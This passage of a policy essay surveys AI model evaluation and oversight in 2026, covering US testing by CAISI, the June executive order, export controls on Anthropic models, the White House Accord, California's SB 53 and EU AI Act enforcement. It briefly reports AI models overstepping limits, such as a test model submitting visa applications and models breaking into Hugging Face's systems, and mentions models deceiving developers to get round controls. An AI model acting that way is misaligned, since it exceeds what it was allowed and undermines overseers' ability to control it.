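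A voluntary system also puts the companies that join it at a disadvantage. Evaluators may uncover misconduct, and a court can order a company to hand over the evaluators' work, as one did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. A developer that doesn't invite evaluators avoids this risk. Charnock and colleagues fear that the risk will discourage companies from taking part or from giving deep access, which is a good argument for making the assessments compulsory.

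Taking a concern to the board may not be enough when it threatens the company's main product, because directors also have to consider the cost of delay. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators eventually to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. In Britain the obvious choice would be AISI, which could warn the prime minister but not order the company to stop.

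## The US government and frontier models in 2026

The US government held back the most advanced models of two American companies in the summer of 2026. Its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has no more legal power than AISI. Officials elsewhere in the government made the decisions to hold back the models.

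### CAISI's voluntary tests

CAISI tests American models that developers choose to give it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models so the government could assess the models' capabilities and security before release. CAISI was to lead the work, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let CAISI test their models, so five large developers now take part. CAISI also evaluates foreign models and, at least in theory, coordinates federal agencies' work on AI risks.

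CAISI has about $15 million this year. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The UK's AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Even so, Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

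No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so an administration can change them without asking Congress. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. The White House's hostility to Anthropic seems to have been part of the reason. In May the Commerce Department took the description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation. Publication is the weakest degree of force an assessment can have, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

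A developer can still disclose what CAISI tells it. But the system cards that credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list none found by CAISI. The cards may understate CAISI's work, since Brundage and colleagues credit both institutes with useful findings.

### The executive order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. In May the White House drafted an executive order on testing such models, but shelved it. It then revised the order, and President Trump signed the new version on 2 June. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

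The order gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The shelved draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

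No test result obliges a developer to delay a release under the order; the NSA's threshold determines only which models the framework covers. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Before the May draft, some officials had likened their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both versions of the text forbid this. The order also creates no legal rights against the government, so a developer cannot sue to enforce it. It calls for binding instructions only to protect the government's own computers, giving the cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian agencies' systems.

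CAISI does not appear in the order. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. BGR notes that the May draft did not include the Commerce Secretary's role. A month after three more developers agreed to let CAISI lead their evaluations, the White House put an intelligence agency in charge of the tests that determine a model's status.

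Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Law firms advised clients to prepare for it even though it is voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days of government access, and says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes a similar point about the classified benchmarks and the review window. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing, which overlooks the agreements CAISI had made in May.

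### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls normally limit what a company may supply to foreigners, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that these forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public access altogether. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before letting them back on the market. The models had returned by 4 August, when Forlini (2026) described the episode as over in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

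OpenAI received a request instead of a legal order. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said it was limiting the preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI launched the model generally on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

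The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. On 4 August officials went through it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, but did not plan to publish it. Forlini could not establish whether the text was final, while the Center for American Progress says the administration had reportedly finalised it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were also unhappy. This is understandable, since a company outside the meeting would not know which abilities might trigger a review of its next model or what to fix beforehand. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information.

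### What part CAISI's tests played

CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect on what happened to Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI apparently tested the model days before the government took it offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence, although the decision was formally his department's.

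The same people shaped the effort to restore access. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Wiles and Bessent were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company. Another White House official, Ryan Baasch, pushed for terms that were friendlier to industry and closer to what Sacks wanted. Transformer describes CAISI's part in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6 as peripheral too, though it gives much less detail about that case.

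Other documents support this account only indirectly. The June order leaves CAISI out and lets the NSA decide which models to cover, and Commerce's place in the consultation was an afterthought. But the May agreements gave CAISI the leading role in testing, and according to Transformer, CAISI was reportedly going to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. CAISI's findings may also have influenced officials who never mentioned them. If the results reached Bessent and convinced him that Mythos was dangerous, the test mattered even though he and his colleagues went on to argue about other things.

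CAISI could not publish its reports after June, and the officials who acted did not have to publish theirs. CAISI's assessments were not binding, and the government made binding decisions without a published assessment to support them. The railway regulator, by contrast, published its case against train control. Nobody outside the government and OpenAI can tell whether GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July because it had passed a test, because OpenAI had changed something, or because officials were tired of the argument. Rival developers therefore can't learn from the episode how to prepare their own models, and Congress can't judge whether taking Mythos and Fable off the market was a proportionate response to what the testers found.

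### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. It says the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it, as a licensing authority would, but without explicit authority from Congress. Companies cooperate with government requests because they saw what happened to Anthropic, so the export controls act as a threat behind every later request. OpenAI's limited preview, two weeks after the controls, shows that the threat works.

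The administration maintains that the scheme is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order expressly denies any power to license. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president, JD Vance, was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The administration could also point out that the framework did not yet exist on 12 June, so Anthropic cannot have lost its models for refusing to join it. The Commerce Department acted under its separate powers over exports.

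That answer is correct about the law, but it leaves out the incentive to comply. A company that has just seen the government remove a competitor's product has good reason to treat a request as an order, whichever power the government used. The phrase "green light" suggests OpenAI was waiting for permission. The White House's reported request in September that AISI wait for American tests also makes the arrangement look routine.

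Still, the process may be less orderly than "licensing" implies. Someone who applies for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, expects a decision by some date and can challenge a refusal. GPT-5.6 went through a process closer to a negotiation. If a developer declined a request and released its model anyway, that would settle how voluntary the process is, but none appears to have tried.

The think tank worries more about abuse. With secret rules, it argues, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or delay a company's release while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. It also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration's feelings about a company apparently did affect the testing office itself when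 Burns was removed. The Defense Department had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and observers who know this will wonder whether the controls of 12 June were a response to hacking risk or part of that dispute.

Two of the president's closest officials pressed for Anthropic's models to return, and the models returned within eight weeks. This doesn't fit a simple vendetta against the company very well. A published finding would have helped the administration, because it could have shown that the danger was real.

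### The case for emergency discretion

A government may need to stop a dangerous model before it has complete rules for doing so. Writing a rule takes months, and a model that can break into computer systems could do serious harm in its first days on the market. Officials may also have good reasons to keep a finding secret. For example, a detailed report on how a model gets past a bank's defences would help anyone trying to rob it.

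The Center for American Progress accepts much of this. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule him.

The outcome in June also counts in favour of discretion. If Forlini is right that Anthropic strengthened its security before the models came back, the controls led to the kind of fix a good mechanism should produce, faster than most mechanisms would, and CAISI had no power to require it.

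But urgency justifies only a short interruption. It does not justify keeping the general criteria secret in August, when the government had already had 60 days to write them and was showing them to the companies it would test. Publishing an attack method would be dangerous, but officials could still publish a summary giving the type of ability that worried them and the condition the company had to meet before release. GPT-5.6 is a weaker case for emergency power than Mythos, since it was not yet on the market and officials could have set a date for finishing their review. An emergency power could also lapse automatically unless the government gave reasons for renewing it. This would give officials time to act while putting pressure on them to finish the assessment.

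### The White House Accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. An executive order issued the same day directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

Each company makes four promises, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The company will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it as well. A committee of independent directors will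 receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

These promises go further than a capability test. CAISI can find that a model is good at hacking, but the auditor is supposed to find out whether the company would notice if the model started hacking. The Accord also gives someone the job of acting on the results, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do. On paper, the auditor reports problems to a group of directors with authority over the company's management.

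The Accord is weak on who chooses the auditor and what happens to the report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and set the terms of the work, which is the kind of influence that Brundage and colleagues wanted to limit. None of the four promises requires a company to publish an audit or send it to the government. A company's directors could read that the monitoring of a profitable model has failed, delay the repair until after the next release, and never tell the public.

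Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and continues to oppose federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented the Accord as a start. According to the Accord's text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

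### The December commitments

The Accord had no deadlines when it was signed. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set some. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and made a softer promise that they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

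The timetable leaves little time for auditing. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the committee meets, and the minimum standards might not exist until the day of the meeting. The directors could confirm in January that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards. Assessing whether the controls work would have to wait for a later meeting, for which the statement gives no date.

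The dates are still an improvement, because a journalist or member of Congress can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, much as a committee can use GAO's list of open recommendations.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His three deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

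The charter gives the Force 120 days, or until 12 February 2027 if counted from its first meeting. By then it must report to Trump and Wiles on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At the first meeting, the president's science advisers were also asked to study AI risk. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

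The table puts the six questions to the Accord, including the December dates, and to the Force's report.

| Question | The Accord | The Force's report |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A problem that the internal team or the auditor finds | Delivery of the report |
| Who must act? | The company and its board committee | Nobody; Trump and Wiles receive it |
| By when? | Dates for setting up the controls, none for fixing a problem | About 12 February 2027 for the report, none for a reply |
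| What if nobody acts? | The company can continue to train and release models | Existing policy continues |
| What is the sanction? | None in the Accord | None |
| Who can appeal? | Nobody | Nobody |

Existing law provides limited sanctions. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Ferguson leads the Force's committee on law enforcement. Breaking a promise in the Accord is not an offence in itself, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that claimed to have passed an audit it had never commissioned would therefore risk FTC action, while one that truthfully announced it had dropped its auditor probably would not.

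Kupor has suggested a firmer arrangement. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an interview in which he discussed letting outside auditors report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check compliance and take enforcement action. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said. This would fix one of the Accord's main defects, which is that a board can be the last to hear of a serious finding. CAISI would be an obvious choice to check compliance, but it would need far more than $15 million a year to cover six companies.

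Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, the Force includes the heads of the agencies that would carry out its advice. If the report recommends that the FTC open more investigations, Ferguson can order them immediately. The president can put other recommendations into an executive order without waiting for Congress.

One drawback of this closeness is that Sacks, who Clayton said would lead the risk study, was among those who fought over the controls on Mythos. A study of "model control and accountability" should examine how the government handled that case, which would require him to assess his own side of the argument. The Force may also disband once it reports, because a White House account of its first meeting says it was established for 120 days. Unless Trump extends it, nobody will be left to ask what became of its recommendations. British public inquiries have the same problem. Representative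 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

Incident reporting may be the first area in which the Force has to choose between asking companies to act and requiring them to. Michael is designing a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders have already told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". But under its charter, the Force is still supposed to study whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government at all.

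## California: a commissioned report that became a statute

California already imposes the kind of reporting duty that the Super Intelligence Force is studying. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that duty into law in September 2025 as Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill and commissioned a report from outside experts. SB 53 adopted much of their advice on disclosure but left out the independent checks they considered essential.

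### A veto and a commission

Senator Scott Wiener wrote the stricter bill, SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes both bills. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor, under standards set by a new state board. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused harm, its developer could have been fined up to 10 per cent of the computing cost of training it, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

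In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that the state must adopt safety protocols. This made it harder for him to reject a second bill that followed the evidence he had asked for.

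He gave the job to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) neither supports nor opposes any bill. It offers principles that "state officials could consider", so, like GAO's policy options, it has no named addressee.

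The report mainly argues that outsiders know too little about frontier models to regulate them well. It cites an index of how much major developers disclose, on which they averaged 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for their models' effects once in use. It also notes that tobacco and oil companies kept much of their research on the harm their products did from the public. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of doing the same, but they conclude that governments should require disclosure and have independent experts check it, an approach they call "trust but verify".

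### What the statute kept

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest requirements. They must publish a safety framework that, in Carnegie Endowment's (2025) summary, explains how they test for catastrophic risk, protect against it, respond to dangerous incidents and secure their systems. The table compares the law with the report.

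| Subject | The report | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risk | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new model | Adopted |
| Training data and effects in use | Developers or distributors should disclose both | No such duty, though a 2024 law covers training data | Left out |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers must report within 15 days, and the public may report | Adopted, with a narrow definition |
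| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law | Protects employees who work on these risks, but not contractors | Adopted in part |
| Third-party assessment | "Essential", with legal protection for outside researchers | Developers must say how far they used outside assessors | Weakened to a disclosure |
| Who is covered | Thresholds that are easy to update, and caution about using company size | Computing power and revenue, which only the Legislature can change | Weakened |

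The framework is the strongest part of the law. A company that breaks its own published rules faces a civil penalty, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. But the company writes the rules, and the law sets no standard for them. The company can also change a rule it finds inconvenient, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million.

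A developer also doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. It must publish its report on the model before or on the day of the release, and the state has no deadline by which to object. If the attorney general thinks a company has broken the law, the state has to sue, and the company can defend itself in court.

The working group advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that incident reports would not overwhelm officials. The Legislature went further. Developers must report four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm. The theft of a frontier model, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if it happens outside tests meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

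It is unclear whether a company would have to tell California about an incident like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, because nobody was reported hurt. The working group also wanted the agency that collects reports to be able to widen the reporting criteria as it learned more. The committee's summary does not mention any such power for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

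The whistleblower rules do follow the report's advice to cover more than lawbreaking. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has broken no law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The working group had left open whether to include contractors, because this would cost more. The Legislature removed contractors in the last round of amendments, and the committee noted that outside testers and auditors lost protection as a result.

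The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the state now has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover breaches. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

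### Why this report led to a law

SB 53 predates the final report, so the report did not create it. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Its whistleblower protections and planned public computing cluster had already appeared in SB 1047.

But a bill was already pending, so Wiener could add the report's advice by amending a text that had passed one house, and his staff did not have to find a sponsor or begin a new round of hearings. The committee's analysis quotes the report on almost every subject and says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The Act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also cite the report.

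It also mattered that the governor had asked for the advice. In its letter of support, Anthropic told legislators that the bill followed Newsom's direction and his working group's approach, an argument aimed at Newsom, who alone could veto it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, which opposed the bill, quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. Much of this was symbolic use in Weiss's sense, with each side citing the report for a position it already held.

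The opponents had a point about the thresholds. SB 53 concentrates on the largest developers even more than SB 1047 did, so it doesn't resolve the objection in Newsom's veto message. But it places a lighter burden on companies. SB 53 has no ban on releases, no state board, no compulsory audit and much smaller fines, and Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what many frontier developers already did. A bill this light might have become law without the report. The report probably did more to help Newsom sign a second bill than to determine what was in it.

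The legislative calendar helped too. The Legislature finishes its year's work in mid-September, and a bill that misses the date has to wait until the next year. The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the amended version by 29 votes to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, 104 days after the final report, which is less time than the British government took to answer the Lords committee on public inquiries.

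Moving quickly had drawbacks, however. The amendments that removed the audits and cut the penalty appeared only in the week before the committee's hearing on 11 September, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. With days left, supporters had to choose between a weaker law and none that year. The law also lost some flexibility. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, but the final version only lets the state's technology department recommend changes to the Legislature.

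### The Gladstone AI plan

The US State Department had no such advantages when it commissioned an action plan on advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a small American company. In 2024 Gladstone published the plan, which proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to have a federal licence. This is a much stronger measure than anything in the California report.

The department commissioned the plan, but its job is foreign policy and it could not set up a licensing system for American developers. Congress could have done so, but it had no duty to respond to a plan it had not commissioned. No licensing law followed. Two years later, in his order of June 2026, President Trump expressly declined to authorise a mandatory licence.

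Sending the plan to the wrong body only partly explains the outcome. A licensing requirement is harder to pass than a disclosure rule, whoever receives the advice, and California's governor had himself vetoed a bill that would have banned unsafe releases. But the State Department had no bill to amend, while a congressional committee with a bill in progress could have adopted the parts its members found acceptable, as California's legislators did.

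### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer, Cuéllar and others (2026), examines how California is putting the law into practice. It describes a state still making basic choices, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Some dangers that were hypothetical in 2025 have since been documented, including models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

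There is little evidence yet on how well the law works. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents from 1 January 2027. The first summary of whistleblower reports and the technology department's first advice on definitions are due at the same time. Until then, the public can read what companies have chosen to write in their frameworks but has no official count of incidents.

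Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and say it empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, but Americans for Responsible Innovation says it provides no systematic way to do so. The committee's summary of the law supports the group's criticism. Officials receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and the attorney general can punish false statements, but nobody in the state government has the power to test a model or inspect a company. The Carnegie report also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

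The writers know the law firsthand, but they are also judging their own idea. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report, and Cuéllar helped lead the working group. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and another of the writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that companies submit under the law.

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports California's approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

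### State laws on outside audits

Several states have since taken up the part of the report that SB 53 left out. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares their laws. The table lists the main ones, with New York's added.

| Law | What it says about outside assessment | Consequence of a bad result |
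|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Large frontier developers must have a yearly audit from 2028 | None listed |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | The state approves verifiers, but developers need not use them | None listed |
| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | None listed; the law regulates auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | A pilot with up to five approved verifiers, which companies may use | None listed, but a good result can help a company in a civil case |
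| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Apparently no compulsory audit | Does not arise |

Illinois has gone furthest. An Illinois developer that skipped its audit would presumably break the law. But Kalkar and colleagues list no fine, delay or duty to fix the problems for a developer that is audited and does badly. They also name no state body that approves the auditors, who must only be "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies. A firm that depends on a developer's fees is not independent in the ordinary sense, so the law's effect will depend on how strictly Illinois interprets those words.

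California is doing the reverse, building a supply of approved auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The two laws might complement each other, since a developer that needs an audit under Illinois law in 2028 could choose a verifier approved by California.

An unfavorable audit could still have indirect effects in California. If an auditor found that a large developer had broken its own safety framework, the finding would be evidence of a violation of SB 53, for which the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the auditor would take a risk by reporting the finding, because SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors.

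New York considered audits too. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that bills in New York and Illinois would require annual audits, but New York's RAISE Act does not appear in Kalkar and colleagues' list of laws on independent verification. In other respects, the act was initially tougher than California's law. The version the Legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and up to $30 million for a repeat, and protected contractors who raised concerns.

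On this account, Connecticut is the only one of these states whose law gives legal effect to a result, and that effect favours the company. A developer that is sued could cite its verification as evidence of good conduct. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them than a strict one.

### How independent verification would work

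An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues describe in detail how one should work. Proposals in Congress would also license such organisations nationally.

Suppose an employer wants to use a general-purpose model to screen job applicants. Lawmakers would already have decided which uses need outside verification, so that the verifier could not create work for itself. Screening applicants might be one of those uses, but drafting emails with the same model would not. The verifier would first record a plan that named the version of the model, the question to answer, the people affected and the evidence it needed. The developer would supply information on how it built and tested the model, and the employer would supply logs, complaints and details of how staff used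 the results.

If the developer refused a request, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If the information didn't exist, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want the rules to count this as a proper result, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad finding by withholding the data.

The company would then fix the problems or dispute the findings with reasons. The verifier would test the fixes, and a different verifier would review any technical dispute. The full report would go to the company and the body that oversees verifiers, while the public would get a shorter statement of the result and its limits. The result would apply only to that version and use.

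This last condition fits badly with an annual audit. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, so an Illinois audit could be out of date for most of the year. Annual audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as a company's security practices and how its managers make safety decisions.

Kalkar and colleagues also argue that current laws focus too much on catastrophic risks and the companies that build frontier models. They want verifiers to examine ordinary harms at the hospitals, employers and public agencies that use AI. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation business, so they would benefit from a larger market, but testing the model alone would reveal little about whether an employer's screening process was fair.

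### When the developer pays

A developer that hires its own auditor can choose the one whose terms suit it. Suppose one auditor wants three months, access to internal records and the right to publish, while another offers to finish in two weeks and show the developer a draft. A developer with a launch date has a reason to prefer the second, and it could still truthfully announce that independent experts had audited the model. Even without lying, the auditor might soften its report to avoid losing next year's contract.

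A weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because customers and officials who trust it may stop asking questions. Kalkar and colleagues cite research in which one respondent said that a verifier who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many know the companies' staff socially or share their views about which risks matter. Even an evaluator with no financial interest in a result could therefore overlook what others in the field overlook. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skills independently, as forensic laboratories do with their analysts, and bringing in people who know the setting where the system will be used.

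They propose handling payment through a common fund that would separate the companies from the evaluators who examine them. Its administrator would choose the second verifier in a dispute and pay for the review out of a protected reserve. A developer could no longer punish a critical auditor by hiring someone else. But the administrator would gain much of the influence the developer lost, and would need protection from the companies and politicians.

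Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having the company pay its auditor, but say only that these need urgent exploration. Their firmer proposal is an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. That threat would discourage auditors from being too lenient and so counter the pressure from developers not to be too strict.

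They would also require each audit to state, on a four-level scale, how much confidence it deserves. The lowest level matches current best practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, even auditors with no ties to the developer may be unable to promise that the company has not misled them.

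## The European Union and China: assessments with legal consequences

The European Union (EU) lets developers release AI models without approval, but its officials can investigate a model and make the company withdraw it after a bad evaluation. Chinese officials examine a chatbot before release and can keep it from the public until they accept its test results. Both go further than Illinois, whose audit law lists no consequence for a developer that does badly in an audit.

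### The European route, step by step

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts general-purpose models under the AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission. A developer doesn't need the Office's permission to release a model. But it must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and it must assess and reduce the model's "systemic" risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

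Five articles of the AI Act show how a concern about a model can lead to a fine. Under *Article 90*, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the most advanced class, which faces stricter duties. The panel has 60 independent experts (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). At least a simple majority of members must agree to an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025).

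After an alert from the panel, the Commission may use its powers but doesn't have to. It must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit, but it doesn't have to answer the panel. An alert therefore binds the Commission less than an NTSB recommendation binds the US Transportation Secretary, who must at least reply. The Commission can also act without an alert. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer.

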